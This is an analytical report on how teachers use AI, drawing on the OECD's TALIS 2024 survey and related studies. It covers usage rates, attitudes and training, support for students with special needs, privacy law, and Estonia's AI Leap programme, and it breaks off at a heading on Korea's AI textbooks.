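About 75% of teachers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had used AI, compared with 14% in France and fewer than 20% in Japan. National wealth doesn't explain the differences. Viet Nam, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Brazil had rates among the ten highest, while Finland, Italy and Iceland were well below the average.

Government policy may explain part of Singapore's figure. Singapore's education ministry has added AI features to the national learning platform since 2019. One recommends work based on a student's earlier answers, another drafts feedback on short answers, and a third helps teachers analyse what a class has written. A teacher who used only these features, and never a general-purpose chatbot, could truthfully answer yes to the survey question. Singapore's 75% and New Zealand's 69% may therefore reflect different habits.

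Teachers' use of AI also varied with the age of their students. In the 15 systems that also surveyed primary teachers, they generally used AI less than lower secondary teachers did, with the biggest gap (19 percentage points) in Australia. Upper secondary teachers used AI more than lower secondary teachers in four of the eight systems that surveyed them, by 13 percentage points in Slovenia, for example, and there was no clear difference in the other four.

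### What they used it for

Teachers who had used AI mostly used it to prepare. The table compares the OECD average with France's results, which come from an OECD country note.

| Task | AI users, OECD average | AI users, France |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a topic or summarising it | 68% | 63% |
| Generating lesson plans or activities | 64% | 50% |
| Assessing or marking students' work | 26% | 24% |
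| Reviewing data on participation or performance | 25% | 22% |

These are percentages of users, not of all teachers, and it is easy to confuse the two. A rough conversion is:

share of all teachers = share who used AI × share of users who did the task

In an average OECD country, about 23% of teachers had used AI to plan lessons (0.36 × 0.64) and about 9% had used it for marking. In France, only about 7% had used it to plan lessons, mainly because so few French teachers used AI at all. Those who did used it for much the same things as users elsewhere, although a smaller share planned lessons with it.

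Surveys from Australia, Italy, Slovenia and the United States, cited in the OECD's overview, also found that teachers mainly used AI for preparation. In the American survey, English and social studies teachers were more likely to use it than teachers of some other subjects. The OECD suggests this is because they more often write or adapt their own lessons.

Among teachers who used AI, those in primary schools were often more likely than those in lower secondary to use it for specific tasks. In France, the share who used it to write feedback for students or messages to parents was 32 percentage points higher in primary schools. In the Netherlands, whose figures carry the non-response warning, the share who used it to adjust the difficulty of materials was 26 points higher. AI may be more useful for these tasks with younger children. Fewer primary teachers used AI, so those who did may also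 have been keener and therefore likely to try it for more tasks.

The 36% figure is a poor measure of how many students get the guidance that the OECD recommends, because none of the four tasks in the table requires students to use a chatbot. A teacher could plan every lesson with ChatGPT and never discuss it with the class, or could teach students to question a chatbot's answers without using one to prepare.

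### What teachers thought of AI

The OECD also asked teachers whether they agreed with statements about AI's benefits and risks, and it has published conflicting figures for one of them. On its web page for the *Outlook*, 57% of teachers agree that AI helps to write or improve lesson plans, but the figure in the text of the overview is "around 50%". In a chart based on the survey's own tables, the OECD average is 53%. Vincent-Lancrin, who edited the *Outlook*, shows the same figure in his slides, and so does Schleicher, the OECD's director for education. An average that included countries outside the OECD might be higher, since teachers in some of them were very positive, but the OECD does not explain where the 57% comes from. The table uses the averages from the chart.

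| Statement about AI | Teachers who agreed, OECD average |
|---|---|
| Helps teachers write or improve lesson plans | 53% |
| Lets teachers adapt material to students' different abilities | 52% |
| Helps teachers automate administrative tasks | 45% |
| Enables students to pass off others' work as their own | 72% |
| Makes incorrect or inappropriate recommendations | 66% |
| Amplifies biases that reinforce students' misconceptions | 42% |

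About four in ten also agreed that AI helps them support students individually, and a similar share thought it could put data privacy and security at risk.

Although 53% of teachers believed AI helps with lesson plans, only 36% had used it in the past year, so at least 17% of teachers held that belief without having used it in that time. They may have heard good things from colleagues or the news. The answers therefore reflect AI's reputation as well as teachers' experience.

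Teachers' opinions of AI varied widely between countries. In Viet Nam, 91% agreed that AI helps with lesson plans, as did 87% in the United Arab Emirates, 31% in Denmark and Finland, and 18% in France. In Singapore, 82% agreed, and 74% thought AI could automate administrative work, according to Chan's Straits Times story *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers*.

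The OECD warns that people in some cultures are more inclined to agree with any survey statement. This can't fully explain Viet Nam's answers, because teachers there had the highest agreement on all three benefits in the table but the lowest on students passing off others' work. They seem to have been more favourable to AI, or at least more willing to sound favourable.

Teachers who are enthusiastic about AI can also be critical of it. Singapore had the highest share of teachers who said that AI makes incorrect or inappropriate recommendations. This may reflect frequent use rather than distrust, since people who use a tool often have more chances to catch its mistakes. Teachers gave these answers in 2024 and might answer differently now, because newer models make fewer mistakes on ordinary school subjects.

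The most quoted of these results, usually as a measure of fear, is the 72% of teachers who agreed that AI "enables" students to pass off work as their own. A teacher could agree with that without believing that many students did it, or without being very worried. About seven in ten teachers also agreed that digital resources in general lead students to hand in material from the internet as their own. Teachers worried about copying long before ChatGPT, and there is no sign in the survey that AI had made this worry much more common. Primary teachers were less likely than lower secondary teachers to agree with the statement about AI in 12 of 15 systems, and upper secondary teachers were more likely to agree in five of eight.

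Cheating is also a different problem from the one in the OECD's January 2026 warning. The students in the Turkish maths trial had permission to use a chatbot, and those with the ordinary version still did worse in the exam. The concerns about AI that the OECD reports from TALIS do not include the risk that students learn less from work they do honestly with it. A teacher who thinks only about cheating might decide that the problem is solved once students declare their use of AI, but the quality of their homework would still be a poor guide to what they had learned.

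### Why other teachers had not used it

Among teachers who had not used AI in the past year, who could choose several reasons, an average of about three in four said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it, and about half said AI should not be used in teaching. A third felt overwhelmed by having to integrate new technology. In the *Outlook*, the OECD omits that figure and writes that teachers who have not used AI "report feeling overwhelmed", as if most of them did. The share who felt overwhelmed was above half in Japan, Croatia, Serbia and the Flemish Community of Belgium, but below a fifth in seven countries, including Italy and Brazil.

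About one in ten teachers said their school did not allow AI in teaching. The OECD reports this figure alongside the reasons for not using AI, so it probably covers only teachers who don't use it. Either way, bans were a minor obstacle in 2024, because far more teachers had permission, or at least no rule against AI, and still didn't use it.

The two most common reasons overlap. If three-quarters of non-users lacked the skills and half objected to AI in teaching, at least a quarter gave both reasons. A course on writing prompts might give these teachers the skills without changing their objection. Some might change their minds after trying AI, and others might object more strongly after seeing how students can use it to avoid work.

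In France, 79% of teachers who did not use AI said they lacked the skills, which is close to the average. But because France had more non-users, those who said this made up about two-thirds of all its teachers, compared with roughly half in an average OECD country.

### Who had been trained

Almost 40% of teachers had attended professional training in the past year that included the use of AI. The share exceeded 60% in Kazakhstan, Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It was lowest in France, at 9%, followed by the French Community of Belgium at 16%. The OECD sees the average as a sign that training can adapt quickly, which seems fair because most teachers had first heard of the technology less than two years earlier. For comparison, 67% had attended training on teaching with digital tools of any kind.

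The figure shows how many teachers had training that covered AI, but not how well they learned the subject. Teachers reported which topics their training had included, so a week-long course on AI and ten minutes in a staff meeting could both count. The OECD has no data on how long the activities lasted. Only slightly more than half of teachers said their professional training as a whole had improved their teaching "quite a bit" or "a lot".

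Teachers reported a high need for training in using AI more often than for training in any other subject, including student behaviour and special needs. The share was 29% overall and above 50% in Costa Rica, Morocco and Shanghai. Experienced teachers were more likely than new ones to report a high need (30% compared with 24%) but less likely to have attended training on AI.

Fewer than 20% of teachers reported a high need for AI training in Estonia, Italy and Slovenia, among other places. Teachers there may already have had the skills, or they may not have planned to use AI. In Italy, where use was well below average, lack of interest is at least as likely an explanation as confidence.

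Almost 20% of all teachers reported a high need for training on AI but had attended none. They made up roughly two-thirds of those who reported a high need. Just over half of all teachers in Morocco were in this position, as were about a third in Chile, Costa Rica and Türkiye.

More courses alone might not reach them. When asked what kept them from professional training of any kind, 63% of teachers cited a lack of time, 25 percentage points more than in 2018. Almost 60% cited clashes with their work schedule, and 46% cited cost.

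### Does training lead teachers to use AI?

The OECD notes on its survey web page that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates lead in both AI use and AI training. The table also includes the other systems that the OECD names as having particularly high or low training rates. Positions are out of 54 countries and regions.

| Place | Attended training on AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Over 60% | About 75% (1st) |
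| Singapore | Over 60% | About 75% (2nd) |
| Kazakhstan | Over 60% | Well above average (8th) |
| Korea | Over 60% | Slightly above average (25th) |
| OECD average | Almost 40% | 36% |
| French Community of Belgium | 16% | Well below average (51st) |
| France | 9% | 14% (54th) |

Training and use are clearly correlated at the extremes, with Korea as a partial exception. This correlation doesn't show that training more teachers would raise France's use of AI, although it might.

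Use may instead lead to training. Teachers who already plan lessons with a chatbot may be the first to sign up for an AI course, and a ministry that sees thousands of teachers using AI has a reason to offer one. Or both may have the same cause. Singapore's government built AI tools into the national platform and promoted their use, which gave teachers more tools and probably more training. The OECD has no earlier data on AI training, so the survey can't show which came first.

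Comparing countries also can't show that the trained teachers are the ones who use AI.

| Invented country | Trained teachers who use AI | Untrained teachers who use AI | All who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60 of 100 |
| Southland | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 20 of 100 |

Northland has six times as many trained teachers as Southland and three times as many who use AI. But training makes no difference within either country: trained and untrained teachers use AI at the same rate, 60% in Northland and 20% in Southland. Something else, such as free software or an education minister keen on AI, explains the difference between the countries.

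Comparing groups within one country avoids some of these problems. Australia's primary teachers were 30 percentage points less likely than its lower secondary teachers to have attended training on AI, and 19 points less likely to have used it. Both groups work under the same national policies, but primary teachers teach younger children, which gives them less reason to use a chatbot or attend a course on one.

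The OECD states in its technical notes that TALIS can't establish cause and effect, but it sometimes uses causal language anyway. It says that in about half of the education systems, attending AI training "reduces the likelihood" that teachers report a high need for it, and that this suggests the training worked. In eight systems, trained teachers were more likely to report a high need for more. The OECD suggests that those courses may have been poor, or may have made teachers aware of how much they had to learn. A simpler explanation is that teachers who are interested in AI both attend courses and ask for more of them.

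A ministry could test a course fairly and at little cost. When there are more applicants than places, it could draw lots, as the researchers did with students in the Nigerian after-school programme, and compare the two groups a few months later. AI use would be a poor measure of success, though, because a good course might persuade a teacher to stop marking essays with a chatbot. After a year without AI, TALIS would count that teacher as trained but a non-user. In Korea, where training is widespread but use is middling, the courses may have failed or taught caution, or teachers may have attended them before they had any AI tools to use.

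### Surveys since 2024

Teachers' use of AI has almost certainly grown since the TALIS survey. The OECD's overview cites newer surveys, which are not directly comparable with TALIS but give some idea of the change.

In Estonia, 53% of about 4,000 teachers said in a 2025 survey that they used AI tools in their work. The figure was 66% in primary and lower secondary schools and 50% in upper secondary schools. A year earlier, the share among Estonia's lower secondary teachers was slightly below the OECD average of 36%. Use may have nearly doubled, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, which could account for part of the increase. The overall figure of 53% is also slightly odd, because it is possible only if upper secondary teachers heavily outnumbered the others or the survey included another group with lower use.

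The same survey found that teachers were more likely to use AI if they felt confident, had access to the tools and support from their school, and believed AI had practical benefits. Once the researchers took these factors into account, years of experience made no difference. The OECD concludes that training and relevance matter more than seniority in getting teachers to use AI. This conclusion has the same weakness as the comparison between countries, because using AI also makes teachers more confident, and people tend to stop using tools they find useless.

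University teachers appear to use AI much more than school teachers. In a French survey of 30,000 students, teachers and staff in higher education, 80% of the teachers had used generative AI by 2025. About half had used it to prepare courses and 26% to write exams or other assessments, but only 8% to give marks. Comparing the 80% with the 14% for French lower secondary teachers exaggerates the gap, because the university survey took place a year later and counted anyone who had ever used generative AI, and academics also use it for research. In an international survey of 1,700 teachers in 52 higher education institutions, 68% used AI. In both higher education surveys, teachers rarely used AI during lessons or asked students to use it.

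The OECD concludes that teachers use generative AI no more than their students do. The gap is clearest in Estonia, where 90% of upper secondary students used AI tools for their studies in 2024, compared with 50% of upper secondary teachers in 2025. Nearly all of those students must have had at least one teacher who set homework without having used the AI tools that could do it.

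## Pupils with special needs and the privacy of pupils' data

In the 2024 TALIS survey, 40% of teachers in the European Union who used AI had used it to support students with special educational needs, and 39% had used it to adjust the difficulty of materials (Euronews, 2025). Software can adapt to a student only if it has information about that student, and a disability is among the most sensitive facts a school records.

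### What teachers reported

The need for help is large. On average across OECD countries, 46% of lower secondary teachers worked in schools where more than a tenth of students had special educational needs, according to the OECD's country note on France. The share of teachers in schools with many such students had risen by 15 percentage points since 2018, according to Education International's *Teaching students with Special Education Needs*. Some countries now count "learning support needs" instead, which may explain part of the rise.

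Primary teachers who used AI were often more likely than their lower secondary counterparts to use it to support students with special needs. The largest gap was 36 percentage points, in France, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, a chapter of its TALIS report. In French lower secondary schools, 32% of teachers who used AI had used it this way, so the primary figure must be about 68%. For adjusting the difficulty of materials, the largest gap was 26 points, in the Netherlands, though the Dutch figure is uncertain. Upper secondary teachers used AI less than lower secondary teachers for both purposes. In Croatia, the share who used it to support students with special needs was 19 points lower.

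In France, 14% of lower secondary teachers had used AI, and 32% of those had used it for students with special needs, or about 4% of all lower secondary teachers. If primary teachers were no more likely to use AI, fewer than one in ten of them had used it for this purpose.

### Older software or generative AI?

Much of this may have nothing to do with chatbots, because TALIS defined AI broadly. The OECD's overview suggests that primary teachers may have meant assistive technology or adaptive practice software. Text-to-speech programs, which read a page aloud to a student with dyslexia, existed decades before ChatGPT, and Dutch primary schools were already using software that picks easier or harder sums based on a child's last answers. But a teacher who doesn't think of text-to-speech as AI might have been describing a worksheet that ChatGPT rewrote in simpler language, and the survey can't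 separate these uses.

The difference matters because the tools make different kinds of mistakes. Text-to-speech reads out the words on the page, so a mistake is usually audible. A chatbot that simplifies a text changes the words and may lose part of the meaning. For example, it might shorten "Most substances expand when heated, but water shrinks as it warms from 0°C to 4°C" to "Things get bigger when they get hot". A student who reads only the short version cannot tell that an exception is missing.

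Cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to a tool, can help students with special needs to learn. If software reads a history chapter aloud to a student with dyslexia, the student can concentrate on the history. In a reading lesson, the same software would take over the skill the teacher wants the student to practise. Teachers therefore have to decide which skill a lesson is for before they can judge whether the help is harmful.

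There is very little good evidence on how generative AI affects learning among students with special needs. None of the main experiments behind the OECD's warning was designed to test this. A separate OECD working paper examines how AI could help these students reach their goals, along with its risks and limits, but it reviews possible uses and doesn't trial them. The closest results come from students with low marks, a group that only partly overlaps with students with special needs. In Google's trial in Sierra Leone, weaker students gained least, perhaps partly because they read poorly. Students with dyslexia could have the same difficulty with typed conversation, unless the tutor also speaks and listens.

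A useful trial would give students with the same diagnosis either a generative AI tool or the best older software, then test them on the subject with their usual accommodations, such as extra time or a screen reader. Without a screen reader, a blind student could do badly on the test despite having learned the material.

### A chatbot that teachers can watch and adjust

The OECD wants developers to design educational tools with teachers, and its most detailed example is a prototype chatbot for secondary schools in the Netherlands. The slides *Transitioning from general-purpose to educational-oriented GenAI*, by Topali, Ortega-Arranz and Molenaar, describe teachers as the tool's "architects". Two of the three work at the Dutch National Education Lab AI at Radboud University. Their chapter in the OECD's book gives a fuller account.

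They began by interviewing 10 teachers and 12 students, all of whom had already used generative AI for schoolwork. Nine of the students used it at home to prepare assignments, and three admitted copying its answers. Seven described it as a kind of teacher who was available day and night, and five trusted what it told them without question. One student was more critical: "You don't build anything, someone else does all the work."

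The teachers worried that students relied on AI too much, and that they didn't know what students did with it. The chapter's figures for these worries are hard to interpret because it lists 13 teachers with concerns about overreliance but describes interviews with only ten. The count may include some of the nine teachers who joined a later focus group. Eight teachers then tried the prototype in design sessions and suggested changes. Students gave interviews but did not take part in these sessions, so they had little say in how the tool would record their chats.

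Before a lesson, the prototype let teachers supply course documents for the chatbot to draw on and choose whether it gave hints or direct answers. They could also decide whether overuse by a student led to an automatic response, an alert to the teacher or no action. During and after the lesson, they could read every conversation and see summaries of what students asked about, how often they asked, and who seemed to be copying answers. The prototype also helped teachers prepare feedback.

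Suppose Ms Novak's class is writing about the causes of the First World War. She uploads the chapter they have read and sets the chatbot to offer hints. After twenty minutes, the summary shows that nine students have asked what an alliance is, so she stops the class and explains. The summary also flags that Omar has pasted a whole paragraph into his essay. She opens his chat and finds that he wrote the paragraph himself and asked the chatbot to check the spelling. She might have accused him of cheating if she hadn't read the chat, but in reading it she also saw everything else he had typed.

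### Choosing how often the chatbot is wrong

One unusual proposed setting would let teachers choose the chatbot's level of "hallucinations", the plausible but false answers that language models sometimes produce. The researchers suggest that a teacher might raise the level to make students think more critically, and the OECD repeats the idea in its executive summary.

Language models have no setting that makes a fixed share of their answers false. Developers can raise a model's "temperature", which makes it choose less likely words, but this varies its answers without controlling how many are false. To get one false answer in ten, a developer would probably have to instruct the model to plant errors and keep a record of them. The model's accidental errors would add to that share.

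If 25 students each asked a chatbot eight questions and 10% of its answers were false, they would receive about 20 false answers. Even if they caught three-quarters of these, they would miss five, which the teacher would have to correct afterwards. Students who knew least about the subject or found the text hard to read would be the least likely to notice the errors.

Errors alone may not make students more critical, since many students in the Turkish maths trial seem to have copied GPT-4's wrong answers without following the working. It would be better to use something like the old classroom exercise in which the teacher says that a text contains three mistakes and asks students to find them. That requires no secret error rate, and everyone learns the right answers at the end.

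### What teachers thought of the prototype

The published reactions concern the monitoring function, so there is no evidence on what teachers thought of planted errors. Seven teachers said monitoring would help them see how students were progressing or where they were stuck. Five said it would give them more control over lessons that involved AI. Four weighed these benefits against extra complexity or work, and one of them pointed out that it "does not make your job faster". This is a serious objection, since lack of time was also the main obstacle to training in TALIS. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), a study of chatbots in school classrooms, also warns that adding an AI agent may increase the demands on a teacher who is already managing a class.

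The teachers were reacting to a mock-up with fictional data about students who asked for extra exercises and students who copied answers, and they acted out what they would do. No class used the tool, so the sessions could not show whether it correctly identified copying, whether teachers had time to read the chats, or whether students learned more. The prototype's designers also collected the opinions about it, and teachers who have helped to shape a tool may be reluctant to criticise it.

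*ClassAid* (2026) describes a system that 54 programming students and their instructor used in a real class. The instructor could see students' exchanges with the AI and switch it between direct solutions, hints, an automatic mode and silence. The evaluation covered the quality of the AI's help and users' opinions of it, but not learning. Singapore's national learning platform has some of the same functions. According to the OECD, teachers there can read students' conversations with the Learning Assistant, a chatbot that asks students questions, and limit how much they use it.

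The Dutch study did not look at how students would behave once they knew a teacher could read their chats. Some would probably copy less. Others might stop asking questions that embarrass them, and Khanmigo would then lose one of the advantages students saw in it, that it felt safer than asking a teacher. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) examines how teachers' and students' views differ on who should control classroom AI. A student who wants privacy can also use an ordinary chatbot at home, where the teacher can't see the chat, though the company still has it.

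### Who holds the chats

The OECD asks governments to set clear expectations on privacy, but the tools it recommends work better with more data. A tutor needs a record of past mistakes to choose the next problem, and a teacher needs to see chats to notice overreliance. Privacy by design, which means building a product to collect only the personal information it needs, conflicts with improving the tutor whenever another month of chats would make it slightly better.

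A chatbot can store a student's name, messages, uploaded work and times of use. It may also store conclusions drawn from them, such as "often copies" or "weak at fractions", which can stay on record after they stop being true. A student who treats a chatbot as an always-available teacher may also tell it about private matters, such as a divorce or an eating disorder. Teachers can also disclose private information about students, for instance by asking a chatbot to rewrite a worksheet "for Lena, who has ADHD".

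The arrangements usually differ between a tool that a school provides and a free chatbot at home.

| | School's tool | Free chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how to use the data | Mainly the school, through a contract with the supplier | The chatbot company, through its terms |
| Who may read the chats | Teachers, and the supplier's staff for limited purposes | Some company staff or contractors, but not the school |
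| Use for training new models | Only if the contract and the law allow it | Often allowed unless the user opts out |
| What the chats may be linked to | Class, marks and support needs | The user's account and other conversations |

Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI required ChatGPT users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18, while Anthropic restricted Claude to adults. OpenAI could use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switched this off. Few teenagers read such terms, and a child can easily enter a false date of birth. A student who uses a free chatbot for homework may have agreed to let a company use their essay to improve its models, without a parent or teacher knowing.

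Schools can reduce the conflict without giving up oversight. In Ms Novak's class, a summary showing that nine unnamed students had asked about alliances would have been enough to prompt her explanation. The school could delete the full chats after two weeks and let teachers open an individual one only for a stated reason. Some of the Dutch teachers asked for group reports, which would suit this approach. But one also wanted a file tracking students' progress that teachers could share and reuse, which would create the kind of lasting record that privacy by design tries to avoid.

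### Data protection and England's product standards

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers these records, and the United Kingdom has a very similar law. Schools and companies need a legal basis for using personal data. They must collect only what they need, explain what they do with it and delete it when they no longer need it. Health information, which includes many diagnoses behind special needs, has extra protection. Organisations must also assess the risks before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which would very probably include a system that records and analyses children's conversations.

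When an online service relies on a child's own consent, the GDPR sets the minimum age at 16 but lets countries lower it to 13. Below that age, a parent must agree. The limit is 16 in the Netherlands and 13 in the United Kingdom. Schools usually need a legal basis other than consent, because a student who can't do the lesson without the chatbot isn't free to refuse. Students and parents can ask for a copy of the student's data, including the chats.

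In January 2025, England's Department for Education published additional expectations specifically for AI products in schools. A year later it expanded them to cover mental health, manipulation and students' cognitive development. Products for students should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, explain in language children understand how they use data, and not use personal data for commercial purposes, including training models, without a legal basis. Students generally own the copyright in their essays, so a company also needs permission to train a model on them.

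The English standards contain the same conflict as the OECD's advice. Under these standards, suppliers should protect privacy but also log what students type and alert staff to signs of danger. The logging is defensible, because a school that provides a chatbot has a duty to notice if a student asks it about suicide. But unless the school limits who can open the logs, staff can easily use them to check who works hard. The standards are guidance, not a licensing system, so students can still use products at home that don't meet the standards.

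### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems intended to decide admissions, assess learning outcomes (even when the purpose is to steer a student's learning), determine the level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. A chatbot that explains photosynthesis on request would probably not be high-risk, but one that estimates each student's progress and chooses the next task accordingly probably would be. A version of the Dutch prototype that did more than display chats might also be high-risk.

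Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test the quality of their data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Schools that use these systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, and will have to tell those affected that the systems are in use. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a company can sell an AI marking system in the EU without meeting these duties, though the GDPR still applies.

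Since February 2025, schools may not use AI to infer students' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera that rates how bored a class looks is therefore illegal. The ban does not cover software that infers frustration from a student's typed messages, which tutoring software might do routinely.

### Synthetic data for research

Researchers also want records of students' chats, since these can show how students learn as well as what marks they get. One approach is to remove names before sharing the records. For Stanford SCALE's *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, the company SchoolAI supplied more than 150,000 prompts by over 4,400 teachers, with identifying details removed. Students' chats are harder to anonymise safely, because a student who mentions their village, wheelchair and father's job may be recognisable without a name.

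The OECD proposes synthetic data as another way to expand research. A computer model learns the patterns in real records, such as how marks vary with absence and age, and generates records of invented students that follow the same patterns, which researchers can then study. The fictional data in the Dutch prototype were simpler, made up to show teachers how the screens would work.

Synthetic data can still expose real people. If only one deaf student in a district took advanced physics, a model that learned the records too closely might generate a near copy of that student, marks included. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit this risk. It adds random noise so that the results would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing:

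probability of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same limit must hold the other way round. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including a student's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. If ε is 5, it can multiply the probability by up to about 148.

Stronger protection makes the data less accurate, especially for small groups. With a standard method and an ε of 0.1, the noise added to a simple count is typically around 14 students. That hardly matters in a group of 3,000 but could make a group of 20 blind students appear to have 6 members or 34. Safe synthetic data are therefore least informative about the students with the most to lose from a privacy breach.

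Synthetic data also reproduce only the patterns that the model has learned. If it missed that students with dyslexia do better when a chatbot reads aloud, the synthetic records wouldn't show this benefit. A sensible compromise is to use synthetic data to plan a study and test the code, then run the final analysis on the real records in a secure system that prevents researchers from copying them.

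## What the OECD recommended and what Estonia, Korea and others have tried

Besides privacy rules, the OECD advises governments to put basic skills ahead of chatbots, support better educational tools, look for evidence that those tools work and give all students fair access. Estonia and Korea had started national programmes by January 2026, but Norway and New York City have since taken chatbots out of classrooms for younger children.

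### The recommendations and the evidence for them

In its online summary, the OECD says students should develop knowledge and independent thinking first without generative AI, then with educational tools, and then with general-purpose chatbots. The book is less strict, ruling out only general-purpose chatbots while students acquire basic skills. A school that started seven-year-olds on an AI maths tutor would be following the book but not the summary.

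The Turkish trial supports caution about ordinary chatbots, since students who practised with one did worse in the exam. Caution also makes sense because a student who can't read a graph can't check a chatbot's reading of it. But nobody has compared students who went through the three stages with students who followed a different order. In the Berlin trial, the closest thing to such a test, students read alone for ten minutes first, and there was no sign that waiting helped.

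The OECD also asks governments to encourage educational tools that developers design with teachers and students. In one example from the OECD's book, researchers worked with ten maths teachers to develop a program for writing chatbot instructions. The program halved the teachers' perceived workload and cut the time needed to produce content from months to hours, but these figures don't measure students' learning.

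The later trial at 19 universities, where instructors designed the tools, provides better support. But teachers wrote the hints for GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, and GPT Tutor did not raise exam scores. No trial described so far has compared a tool designed with teachers to a similar one designed without them, so this advice is sensible but untested.

In the overview, the OECD calls an evaluation of a tool's effectiveness a "minimal requirement" for adopting it. GPT Tutor illustrates the need for one, because students' impressive practice scores didn't establish that they had learned. The rule is hard to follow, though, because products such as Khanmigo change faster than researchers can test them. The OECD also doesn't specify how large a gain a tool must produce or how long the gain must last, so taken literally, an evaluation that found no benefit would meet the requirement.

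The recommendation on equal access covers devices, internet connections, teaching materials and training. It is based mainly on World Bank research, cited by the OECD, which found that high-income countries accounted for 60% of generative AI use in 2025 and low-income countries for less than 1%. These figures don't show that closing the gap in use would improve learning. Giving everyone the same tool could even widen the gap in results, since stronger students gained most in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. If ordinary chatbots do harm learning, equal access would also expose more students to that harm.

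### Teaching students about AI

AI literacy means understanding roughly how AI works, using it well and judging what it produces. The OECD and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for schools in 2025. Its four areas are engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Managing AI includes deciding which work to hand over to it, which is closely related to the problem of cognitive offloading.

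According to the OECD, Czechia teaches generative AI as part of digital skills across all subjects, while Lithuania teaches AI in upper secondary computing. France has online modules on writing prompts and on how AI systems work. In a 2025 survey, 19 of 20 European countries named teachers' own generative AI literacy as a priority.

The OECD points out that in the studies where ordinary chatbots helped students learn, the students were also taught something about using AI. This was true in Nigeria and Indonesia, but neither study isolated the effect of that teaching. At Nottingham, written advice alone did not raise exam scores. A framework that sets out what students should know can't make them want to do the harder work.

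### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's president, Alar Karis, announced AI Leap in February 2025. The name recalls Tiger Leap, the 1990s programme that put computers and internet access in Estonian schools. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants written with help from AI, gives the fullest account. The pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers. The budget was €4 million, or roughly €160 per participant, with half from the education ministry and the rest from private partners such as the telecoms company Telia.

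OpenAI and Google supply the chatbots. Teachers have had free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini since August 2025. Students have a separate app that uses OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Before the launch, the EU's education information network, Eurydice, reported that Estonia had also opened talks with Anthropic.

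OpenAI built the Estonian app with researchers at the University of Tartu. If a student requests an essay about the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes it. Educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for how the app should behave, including helping students plan, prompting them to find their own mistakes and suggesting ways to practise a skill in a new setting. The team keeps testing the app against these criteria and adjusting it. It gives short answers and, outside language lessons, responds only in Estonian. These features resemble good tutoring, but GPT Tutor's rules did too, so the resemblance doesn't show that students will learn more.

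Estonia trained teachers before it gave students the app. Teachers in each school meet to compare what works in their subjects, and nine regional managers organise seminars and meetings between schools, according to Euronews.

The original plan was for students to start in September 2025, but schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons. Estonia changed the law in December, and students got the app in late January 2026. Apolitical gives these figures for the following weeks:

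| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers who had activated a premium account | 59% | 71% |
| Teachers using one each week | 1,456 | 3,523 |
| Students who had activated the app | – | 7,700 |
| Students using it each week | – | Just under half of the 7,700 |

By March, only two months after the launch, about 38% of the students had activated the app, and fewer than one in five used it weekly. The organisers say they are not trying to increase use for its own sake. Students who ignore the app may still be using ordinary ChatGPT. The figures for teachers are slightly inconsistent, because the weekly count of 3,523 is 72% of 4,900, which is slightly more than the share who had activated an account. The weekly count may include some people twice, once for ChatGPT and once for Gemini.

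In spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 surveyed teachers in the programme had used AI at work, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) in Estonia's teachers' newspaper, Õpetajate Leht. In the earlier national survey, 47% had never done so. Use has clearly grown, although teachers who answer a training programme's survey are probably keener on AI than average.

Schools differed widely. A member of AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April 2026. The interviewer wrote in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that people in some schools did not even know how to create an account or change a password. AI Leap also held discussions with 950 students at 18 schools. The students said most often that AI can't replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks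 selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026).

None of this shows whether students learned more. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised controlled trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests, chat logs and measures of motivation and persistence. Apolitical said the findings were due in late 2026, but the researchers do not appear to have published any by early December. OpenAI is helping to evaluate its own product, which is a weakness of the trial.

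National coverage also makes it harder to make a fair comparison between students with and without the app, because researchers would have to withhold it from some. They could randomise which version or guidance students receive to find out which works better, but that wouldn't show whether any of them works better than a textbook.

The foundation that runs AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's ethics centre to assess the programme's risks. The centre identified 12, according to a summary by AI Leap, including unreliable marks, weaker relationships between teachers and students, and teachers exhausted by change. Two others are hard to avoid together, because a foreign supplier could raise its prices but an app built in Estonia might be worse and less secure. These are possible harms, not ones the centre observed.

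Estonia expanded without waiting for the trial. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2025) had planned to add vocational schools and each new group of tenth-graders, and Eurydice reported in November 2026 that the expansion across general and vocational schools was under way. Ivo Visak, the foundation's chief executive, acknowledged to GovInsider that the work is "like building a plane while it's flying". This approach does not follow the OECD's advice to evaluate a tool before adopting it.

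### Korea's AI textbooks

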